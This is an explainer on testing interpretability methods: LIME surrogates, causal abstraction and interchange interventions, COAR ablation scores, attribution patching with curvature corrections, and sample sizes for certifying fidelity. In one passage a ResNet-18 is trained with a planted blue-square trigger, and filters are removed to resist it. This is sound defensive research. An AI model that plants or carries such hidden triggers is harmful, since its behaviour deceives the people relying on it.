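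*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, using behaviour that nobody planted. Its automated system, CHIVE, finds surprising responses to real prompts and edits the prompts to find out why the responses occur. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. In another case, a model converting code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. CHIVE tried other prompts and found the same behaviour in MATLAB but never in R or JavaScript, which supports a general claim about the model's conversions to MATLAB but not to the other two languages.

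The researchers then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether edits would change a response. It did no better with any of three tools that describe the target model's internal activity than with the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the concept the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever how they were related. One tool's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

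## Can a linear fit reveal causes inside the network?

All the methods discussed so far change a network's input and record its output. An auditor may also want to know what the network does in between, such as whether a credit model first combines income and debt into a ratio. A surrogate fitted to inputs and outputs cannot show this, even if it predicts every effect correctly. Researchers have therefore fitted linear surrogates to changes inside the network. These surrogates measure internal causes, but their scores reveal less about how the network works than they may appear to.

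### LIME as a causal model with two variables

Researchers can study a network's internal steps by proposing a simple causal model of them and testing it. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the model and matching interventions on the network give matching results. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use this relation to describe many explanation methods, including LIME, in the same terms.

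They start from the observation that feeding an input to a network is an intervention, because it sets the input variables to chosen values. If a surrogate and a network give the same outputs for a set of inputs, they respond in the same way to those interventions. LIME's fidelity is therefore a causal quantity, although its designers did not present it as one. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

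LIME(*H*, *L*, Δₓ) = (1/|Δₓ|) Σ Distance(*L*(*x*′), *H*(*x*′)).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the surrogate, and Δₓ is a finite set of inputs *x*′ close to the input *x*. Distance can be any measure of how far apart two outputs are. The formula averages this distance over the set, so a perfect surrogate scores 0. The AND network and its surrogate for uniform masks differ by 0.25 on all four masks, so the score is 0.25 if distance is the absolute difference.

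This score is a special case of a general measure of how well a simple model approximates a network. The general measure uses one map, *ω*, to translate each intervention on the network into an intervention on the simple model, and another, *τ*, to translate the network's resulting state into a state of the simple model. The researcher also has to choose how to compare that translated state with the one the simple model reaches under the translated intervention, what probability to give each intervention, and how to summarise the comparisons in one number.

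For LIME, Geiger and colleagues compare only the outputs of the surrogate and the network, averaging over the inputs in Δₓ with equal probability. Both translations are identity maps because the surrogate and the network have the same inputs and outputs. LIME's proximity weights would only make some inputs more probable than others.

None of these interventions changes anything inside the network. For scoring purposes, the network and the surrogate are each a causal model with two variables, an input and an output. If the surrogate were a decision tree, someone could read its branches as a series of causal steps, but the score would not compare those steps with anything in the network.

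Geiger and colleagues conclude that LIME and similar methods, used alone, reveal nothing meaningful about the causal steps between a network's input and output. LIME's developers consider the method's ability to work on any model an advantage, but it also means that two networks with the same outputs get the same explanation, even if their internal steps differ.

This conclusion does not affect whether a coefficient can predict what deleting a word would do, because that depends only on inputs and outputs. But more samples, a better baseline or extra interaction terms would not reveal the network's internal steps. Even a surrogate that matched the network on every possible input would leave them unknown.

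### Three ways to add three numbers

A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first adds *x* and *y*, stores *z* separately, and then adds the two stored values. Network A in the table works this way. Networks B and C also give the right sum every time, but they store different intermediate values.

| Network | Stored values | On [1, 3, 5] | On [4, 5, 6] |
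|---|---|---|---|
| A | *x* + *y* and *z* | 4 and 5 | 9 and 6 |
| B | *x* and *y* + *z* | 1 and 8 | 4 and 11 |
| C | *z* − *x* and 2*x* + *y* | 4 and 5 | 2 and 13 |

For all three networks, a linear fit with Gaussian noise gives each of the three inputs a coefficient of 1, and a fit with masks and a baseline of zero gives coefficients of 1, 3 and 5 on the input [1, 3, 5]. Both explanations describe the effects of changing the inputs exactly, but neither can be used to tell the networks apart.

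An interchange intervention can reveal causes inside the network. It runs the network on one input, called the base, but sets an internal value to what it would be on another input, called the source. Suppose the base is [1, 3, 5] and the source is [4, 5, 6]. If the internal value is *x* + *y*, the intervention raises it from 4 to 9. Since *z* is still 5, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14.

Network A outputs 14 when the researcher swaps its first stored value. Network B outputs 12 whichever value the researcher swaps, and network C outputs 7 or 17. So the hypothesis is wrong about B and C, even though both add perfectly.

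One successful swap could be a coincidence, so researchers test many pairs of inputs. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the proportion of swaps where the simple model and the network give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the accuracy is just how often the two outputs match without any intervention.

Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the test on a small network they built by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesis is that the network first compares the shapes within each pair, then compares the two results. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 ways to pair a base with one source and 531,441 ways to combine a base with two sources, one for each within-pair comparison. The network's output matched the hypothesis's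 prediction in every case.

Trained language models rarely match a hypothesis so well. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that study networks' internals, tested whether models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. Adding 17 + 25 involves a carry, but adding 30 + 47 does not. If a model stores the carry somewhere while adding 17 + 25, replacing it with the value from 30 + 47 should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

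Researchers used distributed alignment search to find the parts of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden vectors that best matched the carry in addition. They then swapped those parts from one sum into another. In the best layer, the model gave the answer predicted by the carrying algorithm in 65% of swaps. They had already discarded every pair in which the model got either sum wrong, so comparing outputs alone would have given the algorithm a perfect score. The result does not prove that the model never carries, since the search may have missed where it stores the carry.

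Interchange interventions generally require a difficult search. A researcher needs a hypothesis about the network's steps and a guess at where the network stores each value, and a large network has an astronomical number of possible places. The Stanford AI Lab post suggests using feature attribution to narrow the search. For instance, an internal value that contributes nothing to the output is a poor candidate for *x* + *y*. Linear scores can thus help a researcher choose what to test, but the test itself still requires an intervention.

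### COAR: a linear fit to ablations

Researchers can also fit a surrogate to what happens inside the network. They remove components of the network, such as the filters that detect patterns in an image, instead of input features. They usually do this by ablation, which sets a component to zero or overwrites it with another value.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced a method of this kind, COAR (component attribution via regression), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. For a given image, COAR ablates a random set of components, runs the damaged network and records the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means the network classifies the image correctly. After many repetitions, COAR fits a linear surrogate that uses which components were intact to predict the margin.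 *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that COAR uses the same kind of linear approximation as LIME, applied to components.

Shah and colleagues tried COAR on three image classifiers. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs.

| Network | Dataset | Components | Share ablated each time | Ablated versions |
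|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 |

They then ablated new random sets of components and calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual margins. When they removed 5% of the ResNet-50's filters, the average correlation was 0.65. The best alternative, leave-one-out, which ablates each filter separately and adds up the effects, scored 0.34.

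On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 when the test removed 10% of the filters, the same share as in the fit. It fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%, so the surrogate still worked for somewhat larger ablations. COAR's scores also predicted the effects of ablations in two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2. Shah and colleagues say it was not clear in advance that effects in such non-linear networks would be this close to additive.

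#### How good is a correlation of 0.65?

A correlation of 0.65 means that the predictions account for only about 42% of the variance in the margin across ablations, even after the best possible rescaling.

Correlation also ignores the size of the effects, as the tests of ContextCite did. The least-squares fit should keep predictions at about the right scale for ablations like those it was fitted to. But if the predicted effects of larger ablations were all half their true size, the correlation would not reveal it.

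Whether COAR or leave-one-out is better also depends on what the user wants to know. Leave-one-out measures the exact effect of ablating one filter in the intact network, using a single extra run, so no surrogate can beat it on that question. It does worse in this test because each test ablation removes 1,136 filters at once, and their effects interact. COAR does better partly because it learns from ablations of the same kind. Its coefficients are averages, as in LIME, and describe a filter's effect in a network that has already lost about 5% of its other filters.

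### Choosing components to remove

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to edit networks. To make the ResNet-50 forget a class, they computed COAR scores for some images of that class (the targets) and some images of other classes (the references). For each filter, they then calculated

*t* = (*μ*_T − *μ*_R) / √(*σ*²_T/*n*_T + *σ*²_R/*n*_R),

where *μ* is the filter's mean score over a group of images, *σ*² is the variance of those scores, and *n* is the number of images. A high *t* means that the filter supports correct predictions for the targets more than for the references. They ablated the filters with the highest values. To improve predictions on the targets instead, they ablated the filters with the lowest values.

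Removing eight of the 22,720 filters cut the network's accuracy on photographs of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%. Its overall accuracy stayed the same, and its accuracy on other classes did not noticeably change. The edit also lowered its accuracy on sketches of fences. The table shows this and three other edits.

| Edit | Filters removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget chain-link fences | 8 | 66% | 20% |
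| Help the worst-served group of bird photographs | 210 | 64% | 83% |
| Help the worst-served group of celebrity photographs | 26 | 47% | 85% |
| Resist a planted trigger | 25 | 37% | 84% |

The last edit was to a ResNet-18 that the researchers had trained on pictures of aeroplanes with a blue square added, so that the square alone made it predict "aeroplane". Removing 25 filters mostly corrected this and changed accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most one percentage point. The edit for celebrity photographs had a larger side effect, lowering overall test accuracy by 5%.

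These results are stronger evidence than the correlations because the researchers ablated the filters and measured what happened. They support the general claim that removing these eight filters together makes this network much worse at recognising fences. Pooling scores over images works here because the goal is to change average accuracy over a class, even if a few fences respond differently.

The edits don't show that every score is accurate, since the method only has to find a few filters with large effects. A high *t* doesn't guarantee a large effect. A filter whose mean scores differ by 0.01 with a standard error of 0.001 gets a *t* of 10, while one whose means differ by 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 gets only 5. The results also don't show that the eight filters detect fences. They might detect wire or diamond patterns, or pass on information from other filters that do.

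### What an ablation score leaves out

#### Unnatural internal values

Ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose a network outputs *x* + *c*, where *c* is an internal value that equals 3 for every input. Setting *c* to zero lowers the output by 3, so a linear fit to ablations gives *c* a score of 3. An interchange intervention replaces *c* with its value on another input, which is also 3, so the output doesn't change. Both results are correct, but the ablation score could mislead someone looking for the part of the network that responds to the input.

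Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ablation shifts the network's internal values away from their usual range rather than truly removing a component, and that COAR predicts the effect of that shift. They found that COAR also works with other types of ablation, but its scores then measure a different effect, as LIME's do when its baseline changes.

#### What a component represents

Ablating the stored values of network A on the input [1, 3, 5] lowers the output by 4 or 5. Ablating those of network C has the same effect. A linear fit to these ablations is perfect for both networks and gives them identical scores, even though A stores *x* + *y* where C stores *z* − *x*.

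Scores for a second input, [4, 5, 6], would distinguish A from C, because they are 9 and 6 for A but 2 and 13 for C. But the researcher would still have to work out what the numbers represent, and then test the idea with interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that ablation in general can help show whether a network uses a concept, but not how, because the simple causal model behind it has only a binary variable for whether the concept has been erased.

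#### Components that compensate

Later parts of a network can respond to an ablation in ways that hide its effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers found late-layer neurons that counteract an earlier attention head, and do so less when the head is ablated. Suppose a head adds 3 to the output and these neurons subtract 2 in response. Ablating the head removes the 3, but the neurons also stop subtracting 2, so the output falls by only 1.

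The effect of the ablation is 1, so a surrogate that predicts 1 is counterfactually faithful. That does not mean the head does little in the intact network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* warns that ablation can underestimate a component's importance for this reason, and can also misrepresent what the component did.

### Later work on attention heads

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted COAR to ten models that answer questions about images. They asked each model to name the main object in a photograph and studied which attention heads carry information from the image to the text. To block a head, they replaced its information about the image with an average, which they expected to disturb the network less than zeros would.

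Ablating heads one at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in output. When the researchers blocked random groups of heads and fitted a linear surrogate, it predicted the output well, with an average R² above 0.77 and an average correlation above 0.88 for every model. R² penalises predictions of the wrong size, so these results are better evidence about effect sizes than COAR's correlations alone.

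They then tested the ranking of the heads in two ways. First, they blocked every head and restored them from the highest score down until the model recovered 80% of its normal output. Second, they took the intact model and blocked heads in the same order until less than 20% of the output remained. In both tests, ranking by the linear scores took fewer heads than ranking by attention weights or single ablations.

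Destroying the output took many more heads than restoring it, especially in larger models. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models have redundant heads. These would act like the two features of the OR network, so a linear surrogate could not fully represent them.

Butler and colleagues ablated heads in three groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B, near the start, middle and end of the network, and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They then chose which heads to remove using either ProxySPEX, which allows for interactions between heads, or a linear fit. The network kept more of its accuracy on new questions when they used ProxySPEX. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the variation in later layers, so a purely linear explanation probably misses more there.

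Some linear scores come from the network's own calculations rather than a fit. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) calculates how strongly each component acts on later ones, then removes that influence and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. In Pythia language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between the scores and the drop in performance was 0.72 to 0.96 within layers. The scores therefore order the components of a layer well, but this result doesn't show that they predict the size of the drop.

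Another linear score measures how much each component adds directly to the final output. *reward-lens* (2026) studied reward models, which rate the answers of other language models, and found that this score can be very different from the effect of changing the component. In one example, the three components with the largest direct contributions were all in the last three layers, while the three with the largest effects were in the first two. The largest direct contribution was 5.60, and the largest effect was 30.31. This is probably because early components affect the output mainly by changing what later components do. *reward-lens* recommends using direct contributions only for exploration, and interventions for causal claims.

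### Gradient shortcuts to patching

Measuring the effect of every component separately is slow in a large network. The standard measurement is activation patching, which usually means an interchange intervention on one component. Let *a* be the component's activation, or internal value, *δ* the change that the patch makes to it, and *M* the output. The effect is

Δ = *M*(*a* + *δ*) − *M*(*a*).

Attribution patching estimates this effect by multiplying the gradient of *M* at *a* by *δ*. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The method uses the same approximation as predicting a feature's effect from the gradient at the input, so curvature can make it inaccurate in the same way.

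Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

½ *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* + a remainder,

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *M*, which measures curvature. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of the patch if the curvature changes smoothly. They use the curvature term in two ways. Divided by the size of the original estimate, it gives a reliability score, where a value near 1 or above warns that the error may be as large as the estimate. Added to the original estimate, it gives a corrected one.

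In the saturated classifier from earlier, suppose a patch changes an internal value from 5 to 0 before it passes through the logistic function. The output falls by 0.493, but attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.03. The reliability score is about 2.5, which correctly marks that estimate as unreliable. Adding the curvature term raises the predicted fall to only 0.12, because the curvature changes a lot between 5 and 0. Dividing the patch into five equal steps, and recalculating the gradient and curvature at each one, predicts a fall of 0.489, very close to the actual fall.

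On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82%. Earlier corrections had used the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times larger than the component's curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the component's curvature made the estimates worse than no correction.

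How well the uncorrected shortcut works depends on the model, so a good result on one network doesn't show that it will work on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the shortcut with exact patching in two models that control robots. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5.

#### Single patches and joint patches

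Even exact measurements of each component's individual effect may not predict what happens when many components change at once. For two components, the joint effect also depends on an interaction term, *δ*₁ᵀ*H*₁₂*δ*₂, which Zhang and Wang leave out because the number of such terms grows with the square of the number of components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which tries to use the errors found on some components to correct the estimates for others, gives the same warning.

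The joint effect matters because researchers often use these scores to find a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to perform a task. Mueller and colleagues tested this by keeping the highest-scoring connections between components and patching all the others at once. At each of ten circuit sizes, they measured how far the circuit's behaviour was from the full model's, with 0 as the ideal. In the name task, a model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

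| How connections were scored | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching, one at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gradients averaged between the two inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Exact patching was slightly better than the alternatives on GPT-2, but much worse on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of separate changes may not predict the effect of making those changes together. The second reason cannot explain the whole gap, because attribution patching also scores each connection separately.

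The method in the last row averages gradients at several points along the path from one input to the other. All of the network's internal values change together along this path, so the scores may capture some of the interactions that single patches miss. This could explain the method's advantage on the name task with Qwen-2.5, although it did no better than attribution patching on the multiple-choice questions. A claim about a whole circuit should be tested by intervening on all its parts together, even if each part has been measured precisely.

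## How should such an explanation be tested?

The most direct test of a surrogate is to make changes to the input that were not part of the fit, run the network on the results, and compare the surrogate's predicted effects with the actual ones. The choice of changes matters because a surrogate can predict the effects of one kind of change well and those of another badly. The scores researchers usually report are not based on this comparison.

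### A test procedure

A full test has seven steps:

1. State the claim: the inputs and interventions it covers, the baseline that replaces removed features, and whether effects are changes in probability or in log-odds.
2. Draw new interventions at random from the set that the claim covers.
3. For each one, calculate the effect that the surrogate predicts, run the network to find the actual effect, and record the difference.
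4. Report the errors separately for small and large changes, for different numbers of changed features, and for different distances from the input.
5. Calculate the same errors for simpler predictions: a constant output, the gradient at the input, and leave-one-out, which measures each single effect and adds them up.
6. Refit the surrogate on new random samples and check how far the coefficients and predictions move.
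7. If the claim pools many inputs, repeat the test on inputs that played no part in the pooling.

The new interventions should be chosen to match the claim being tested, rather than drawn from the sampling scheme used to fit the explanation. For example, if the scheme removes each feature with probability one half and there are many features, it will almost never remove exactly one. Testing on more samples from it would therefore provide almost no evidence about the effect of removing a single feature.

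The simpler predictions give the errors a scale. An error of 0.05 is small if the effects are around 0.5, but it makes the predictions useless if the effects are around 0.05. Burger proposes a skill score for this purpose:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of a reference prediction).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, 0 means the surrogate is no better than the reference, and a negative score means it is worse. Burger applies the formula to outputs, but it also works for effects. A constant output, for example, implies that every effect is zero.

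### The procedure on the AND network

To test the claim that the surrogate fitted to uniform masks predicts the effect of removing one or both features from the intact input, the tester can try all three possible removals.

| | Removing one feature | Removing both | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect | −1 | −1 | |
| Surrogate | −0.5 | −1 | 0.17 |
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −2 | 0.33 |
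| Constant output | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Relative to the constant, the surrogate has a skill of 0.83 and leave-one-out has 0.67, so the surrogate looks better on average. That average is misleading for anyone who wants to remove a single feature. The surrogate gets the joint effect exactly right but both single effects wrong by half, while leave-one-out gets only the single effects right. If the network computes AND by multiplying its two inputs, the gradient gives the same predictions as leave-one-out.

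The surrogate's R² of 2/3 doesn't show where the errors fall. A stability check doesn't show this either, because refitting to all four masks returns the same coefficients every time. The skill of 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds, since the rule "any removal lowers the output by 1" predicts all three effects perfectly.

A pooled claim also needs the last step, removing phrases from new texts. In the earlier mixture of AND-like and OR-like texts, every coefficient was 0.5, and only this step would show that removing a phrase lowers the output by either 1 or 0.

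### What R² and deletion tests leave out

*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) takes a high local R² to show that LIME's coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also measures fidelity by R² and describes high fidelity as a sign of a trustworthy explanation.

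R² does not support this inference, because it compares outputs over a whole sample, and the features with the largest effects account for most of the variance. Suppose a network outputs *z*₁ − 0.05*z*₂ and a surrogate outputs *z*₁ + 0.05*z*₂ plus a constant that makes the averages match. Over uniform masks, the surrogate has an R² of 0.99, yet it always gives the second feature's effect the wrong sign. If the second feature is an applicant's sex, this may be the effect an auditor cares about most.

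Deletion tests have a different weakness because they check only how well the explanation ranks the features. They remove the highest-scoring features and record how far the output moves, so doubling every coefficient would leave the result unchanged, as with the tests of ContextCite.

The result can also be hard to interpret. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a deletion-based score of about 0.62 for a model made of boosted decision trees. For both SHAP and LIME, the score was about the same whether the test removed the three top-ranked features or the top 82. The first three features may have produced almost all of the change, or the effects of the other 79 may have cancelled out. An analyst would have to compare the predicted and actual effects of separate removals to tell which happened.

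### CLEAR: error at the decision boundary

White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, introduced CLEAR, a method that tests effect sizes. For each feature, CLEAR starts at the input and changes that feature in regular steps, holding the others fixed, until the predicted class flips. It then uses the surrogate to estimate how far the feature has to move to flip the class. The fidelity error is the absolute difference between the estimated and actual distances.

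In one example, a neural network gave a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. CLEAR's surrogate predicted that the probability would reach 0.5 if glucose fell by 0.512 on the rescaled measure the network used. The actual fall required was 0.557, so the fidelity error was 0.045.

CLEAR also builds its surrogate differently from LIME. It picks about 200 altered inputs, balanced between the classes, so that they cover the space between the original input and the decision boundary. The regression must pass through the original input and may include squares and products of features. CLEAR can also add the flip points it found to the fitting data, with ten times the normal weight.

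White and d'Avila Garcez tested both methods on five datasets, using 100 inputs from each. The table shows the percentage of estimated distances with a fidelity error below 0.25.

| Method | Census income | Iris flowers | Diabetes | Credit default | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| CLEAR | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR, flip points added | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |

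The second row is the fairer comparison with LIME. In the third row, the surrogate is tested on points it was fitted to, so the results do not show how well it predicts the effects of new interventions.

These experiments are strong evidence against relying on R². On the credit data, LIME's surrogates had an average adjusted R² of about 0.7 and classified over 94% of the test inputs correctly, but only 12% of their estimated distances were within the threshold. In one run on the census data, CLEAR's surrogates had an average adjusted R² of 0.97 and classified 98% of inputs correctly, but only 59% of their estimated distances were within the threshold.

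LIME did poorly partly because its surrogate need not match the classifier even at the original input. On the credit data, the surrogate was off by 0.08 at that input. White and d'Avila Garcez also examined an example from LIME's tutorial, in which a random forest classifies irises. In about 20% of the explanations, the surrogate's output differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4.

White and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge that LIME was not designed to estimate these distances, but argue that a satisfactory explanation should describe how a prediction would change if the input were different. That standard is reasonable when users want to know what would reverse a decision. The score is less informative about small changes that stay on one side of the boundary, or about changes to several features at once. It can also penalise small errors heavily where the classifier's output changes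 slowly. If the output rises by only 0.1 per unit of a feature, an output error of 0.05 moves the estimated flip point by half a unit, which is twice the threshold.

### Errors near the input and coefficients that move

Breaking errors down by distance from the explained input can change how accurate a surrogate appears. In Burger's two-dimensional test from earlier, the mean squared error near the explained inputs was 0.1094, about twice the overall error of 0.0536. The contrast is larger in the skill scores, which compare the surrogate with a constant equal to the network's average output on the altered inputs used for the fit.

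| Distance from the explained input | Skill over a constant |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.580 |
| More than 0.7 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 0.742 |

The surrogate therefore removed about three quarters of the constant's squared error overall, but only about a quarter close to the input. Burger fitted these surrogates to the network's yes-or-no decisions. Fitting them to its probabilities instead gave almost the same error near the input, 0.1093, so the information lost by reducing probabilities to decisions does not explain the poor fit. These scores compare outputs, and some of the errors might cancel when the surrogate predicts effects. A tester still has good reason to examine small changes separately.

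In another experiment, Burger kept the random forest, the network's counterpart trained on six features of the Adult census data, and varied only the method of sampling the altered inputs. For each of 250 people, one sample contained real records similar to that person's. For the other samples, Burger shuffled some or all of the columns in those records, which breaks the links between features. Burger then fitted LIME's linear surrogate to each sample and tested it on the person's 50 nearest records in separate data. The table compares each set of coefficients with those from the sample of real records.

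| Altered inputs | Squared error on new records | Distance between coefficients | Top feature differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records | 0.00642 | – | – |
| A second draw of those records | 0.00642 | 0.019 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.00641 | 0.052 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.00658 | 0.048 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.00656 | 0.060 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.01718 | 0.247 | 90.0% |

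Shuffling all the columns moved the coefficients about three times as far as a second draw did and changed the top feature for a fifth of the people, but the error on new records rose by only about 2%. The error therefore gives almost no basis for choosing between these surrogates, even though they predict different effects.

This can happen because features tend to vary together in real records. If people who work longer hours are usually in certain occupations, one surrogate can give most of the weight to hours and another to occupation. Both will produce similar outputs for real people, but they will give different predictions when only the hours change. Burger notes that neither set of coefficients is automatically wrong, since each may describe a different aspect of the forest. The tester has to change the hours and run the forest to find out which surrogate predicts the effect.

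LIME's own sampler did raise the error, to more than 2.5 times that of the first sample. It differs from the other schemes in several ways, including how far it moves each feature, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the increase.

#### A flat R² and a noise floor

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, changed a model's response to one feature and found that LIME's R² barely changed. Patel trained a random forest on the Adult data and, without altering the forest, added a step that replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. With three bands of equal width, for instance, everyone under about 41 was entered as 29. Patel then explained the same 120 predictions with and without this step, for six ways of dividing ages into bands.

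LIME's R² can stay almost the same when its explanation changes by more than the usual sampling noise. The median R² was 0.545 with the original ages and between 0.543 and 0.545 with the banded ones. But with three equal bands, the coefficient for age typically moved by 0.0073, compared with 0.0023 between two runs of LIME on the original model with different random samples. The old and new coefficients may both be correct, because the bands changed how the output depends on age.

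A check of the feature ranking would also have missed the change. The median rank correlation between the original and new feature orderings was at least 0.979 for every set of bands, and the three most important features typically stayed the same.

Patel's comparison with repeated runs is a useful model for the stability step. LIME's coefficient for age changed in all six conditions, but the change exceeded the noise between runs in only two. KernelSHAP's score exceeded its own noise in all six, by factors of 2.4 to 59. Without the repeated runs, a reader could have taken every LIME result as evidence that the bands mattered. The smaller changes may still be real, because Patel used the same random samples with and without the bands, but they are too small to detect by comparing two independent LIME runs.

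### How many model runs a test needs

For an input with 20 features, testing 300 interventions takes 301 model runs, including one on the original input. Leave-one-out takes 21. Refitting the explanation five times, with 1,000 altered inputs each time, takes another 5,000, so in this case the stability check needs by far the most runs.

A user with that many runs could skip the surrogate and query the model about the change of interest. The impossibility theorems limit what a reader can infer from scores alone, but they don't apply to direct queries. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* gives a guarantee for one such question, whether increasing a feature by up to *δ* ever raises the output by *ε* or more.

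The user measures the output relative to its value at the original input, so it starts at 0. The guarantee applies to distinguishing a model whose output never rises above 0 in this range from one whose output reaches *ε* somewhere. The user draws *n* values of the feature uniformly at random from the range and runs the model on each. If any output is above 0, the user concludes that the model is sensitive to the feature. A model whose output never rises above 0 cannot cause a false alarm, so the specificity is 1.

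Now suppose the output does reach *ε* at some value. If the model is *L*-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most *L* per unit of the feature, the output must still be above 0 at every value less than *ε*/*L* away. That stretch has a length of 2*ε*/*L*, counting both sides, so a random draw from a range of length *δ* lands in it with probability 2*ε*/(*Lδ*). All *n* draws miss it with probability (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ, which gives

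sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ.

With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of queries needed rises very quickly when several features can change at once. For *p* features, the draw has to land in the right stretch for every feature, so the chance of success falls to (2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ᵖ. With ten features and the same settings, it is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. Bilodeau and colleagues use the example of ten pixels that might contain a watermark, and estimate that a sensitivity above 90% would take roughly 20,000 queries, close to the 22,000 or so that the formula gives.

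Even this figure is optimistic for some models, because it assumes that the stretch around the peak lies entirely within the permitted range. If the output is highest when all ten features are at their upper limits, only half of each stretch is within that range. The chance that a single query succeeds can then be as low as 0.2¹⁰, and a 90% chance of at least one success takes about 22 million queries.

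Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no strategy for choosing the queries avoids this exponential growth. The user also has to know *L*.

### Certifying an average

The guarantee requires so many tests because it has to rule out even one narrow exception anywhere in the range. Estimating how often a surrogate's predictions fail takes far fewer tests, and that number doesn't depend on the number of features.

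*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes how to attach a statistical guarantee to such an estimate. Asiaee designed the method for interventions inside networks, such as activation patching, but the mathematics would work equally well for a linear surrogate. The tester has to specify in advance a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions, and a rule that scores each test from 0 to 1. For a surrogate, the score could be 1 if the predicted effect is wrong by more than 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The average score over the two distributions is then the surrogate's true failure rate.

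If the tester fixes the number of tests *n* beforehand and draws each one independently, the observed average is within

√( ln(2/*η*) / (2*n*) )

of the true average with probability at least 1 − *η*. For a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this requires 738 tests. A surrogate that never fails needs fewer. If it passes 59 tests out of 59, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 5% of the interventions, since a surrogate with a higher failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time.

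Tests of a claim about one prediction can all use the same input, but a claim pooled across inputs needs a new input for each test, because 1,000 interventions on ten inputs are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about a population.

#### Stopping early

Testers often look at the results as they come in and stop when the numbers are good enough. This invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, because a fluctuating estimate will sometimes look good by chance. Asiaee's method uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after each test. With probability at least 1 − *η*, all of these intervals contain the true average, however many tests the user runs.

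The simplest version divides the permitted error probability *η* among all possible stopping points. The interval after *n* tests gets a share of 6*η*/(π²*n*²), and these shares add up to *η*. This makes the interval wider, so a margin of 0.05 takes about 4,200 tests instead of 738.

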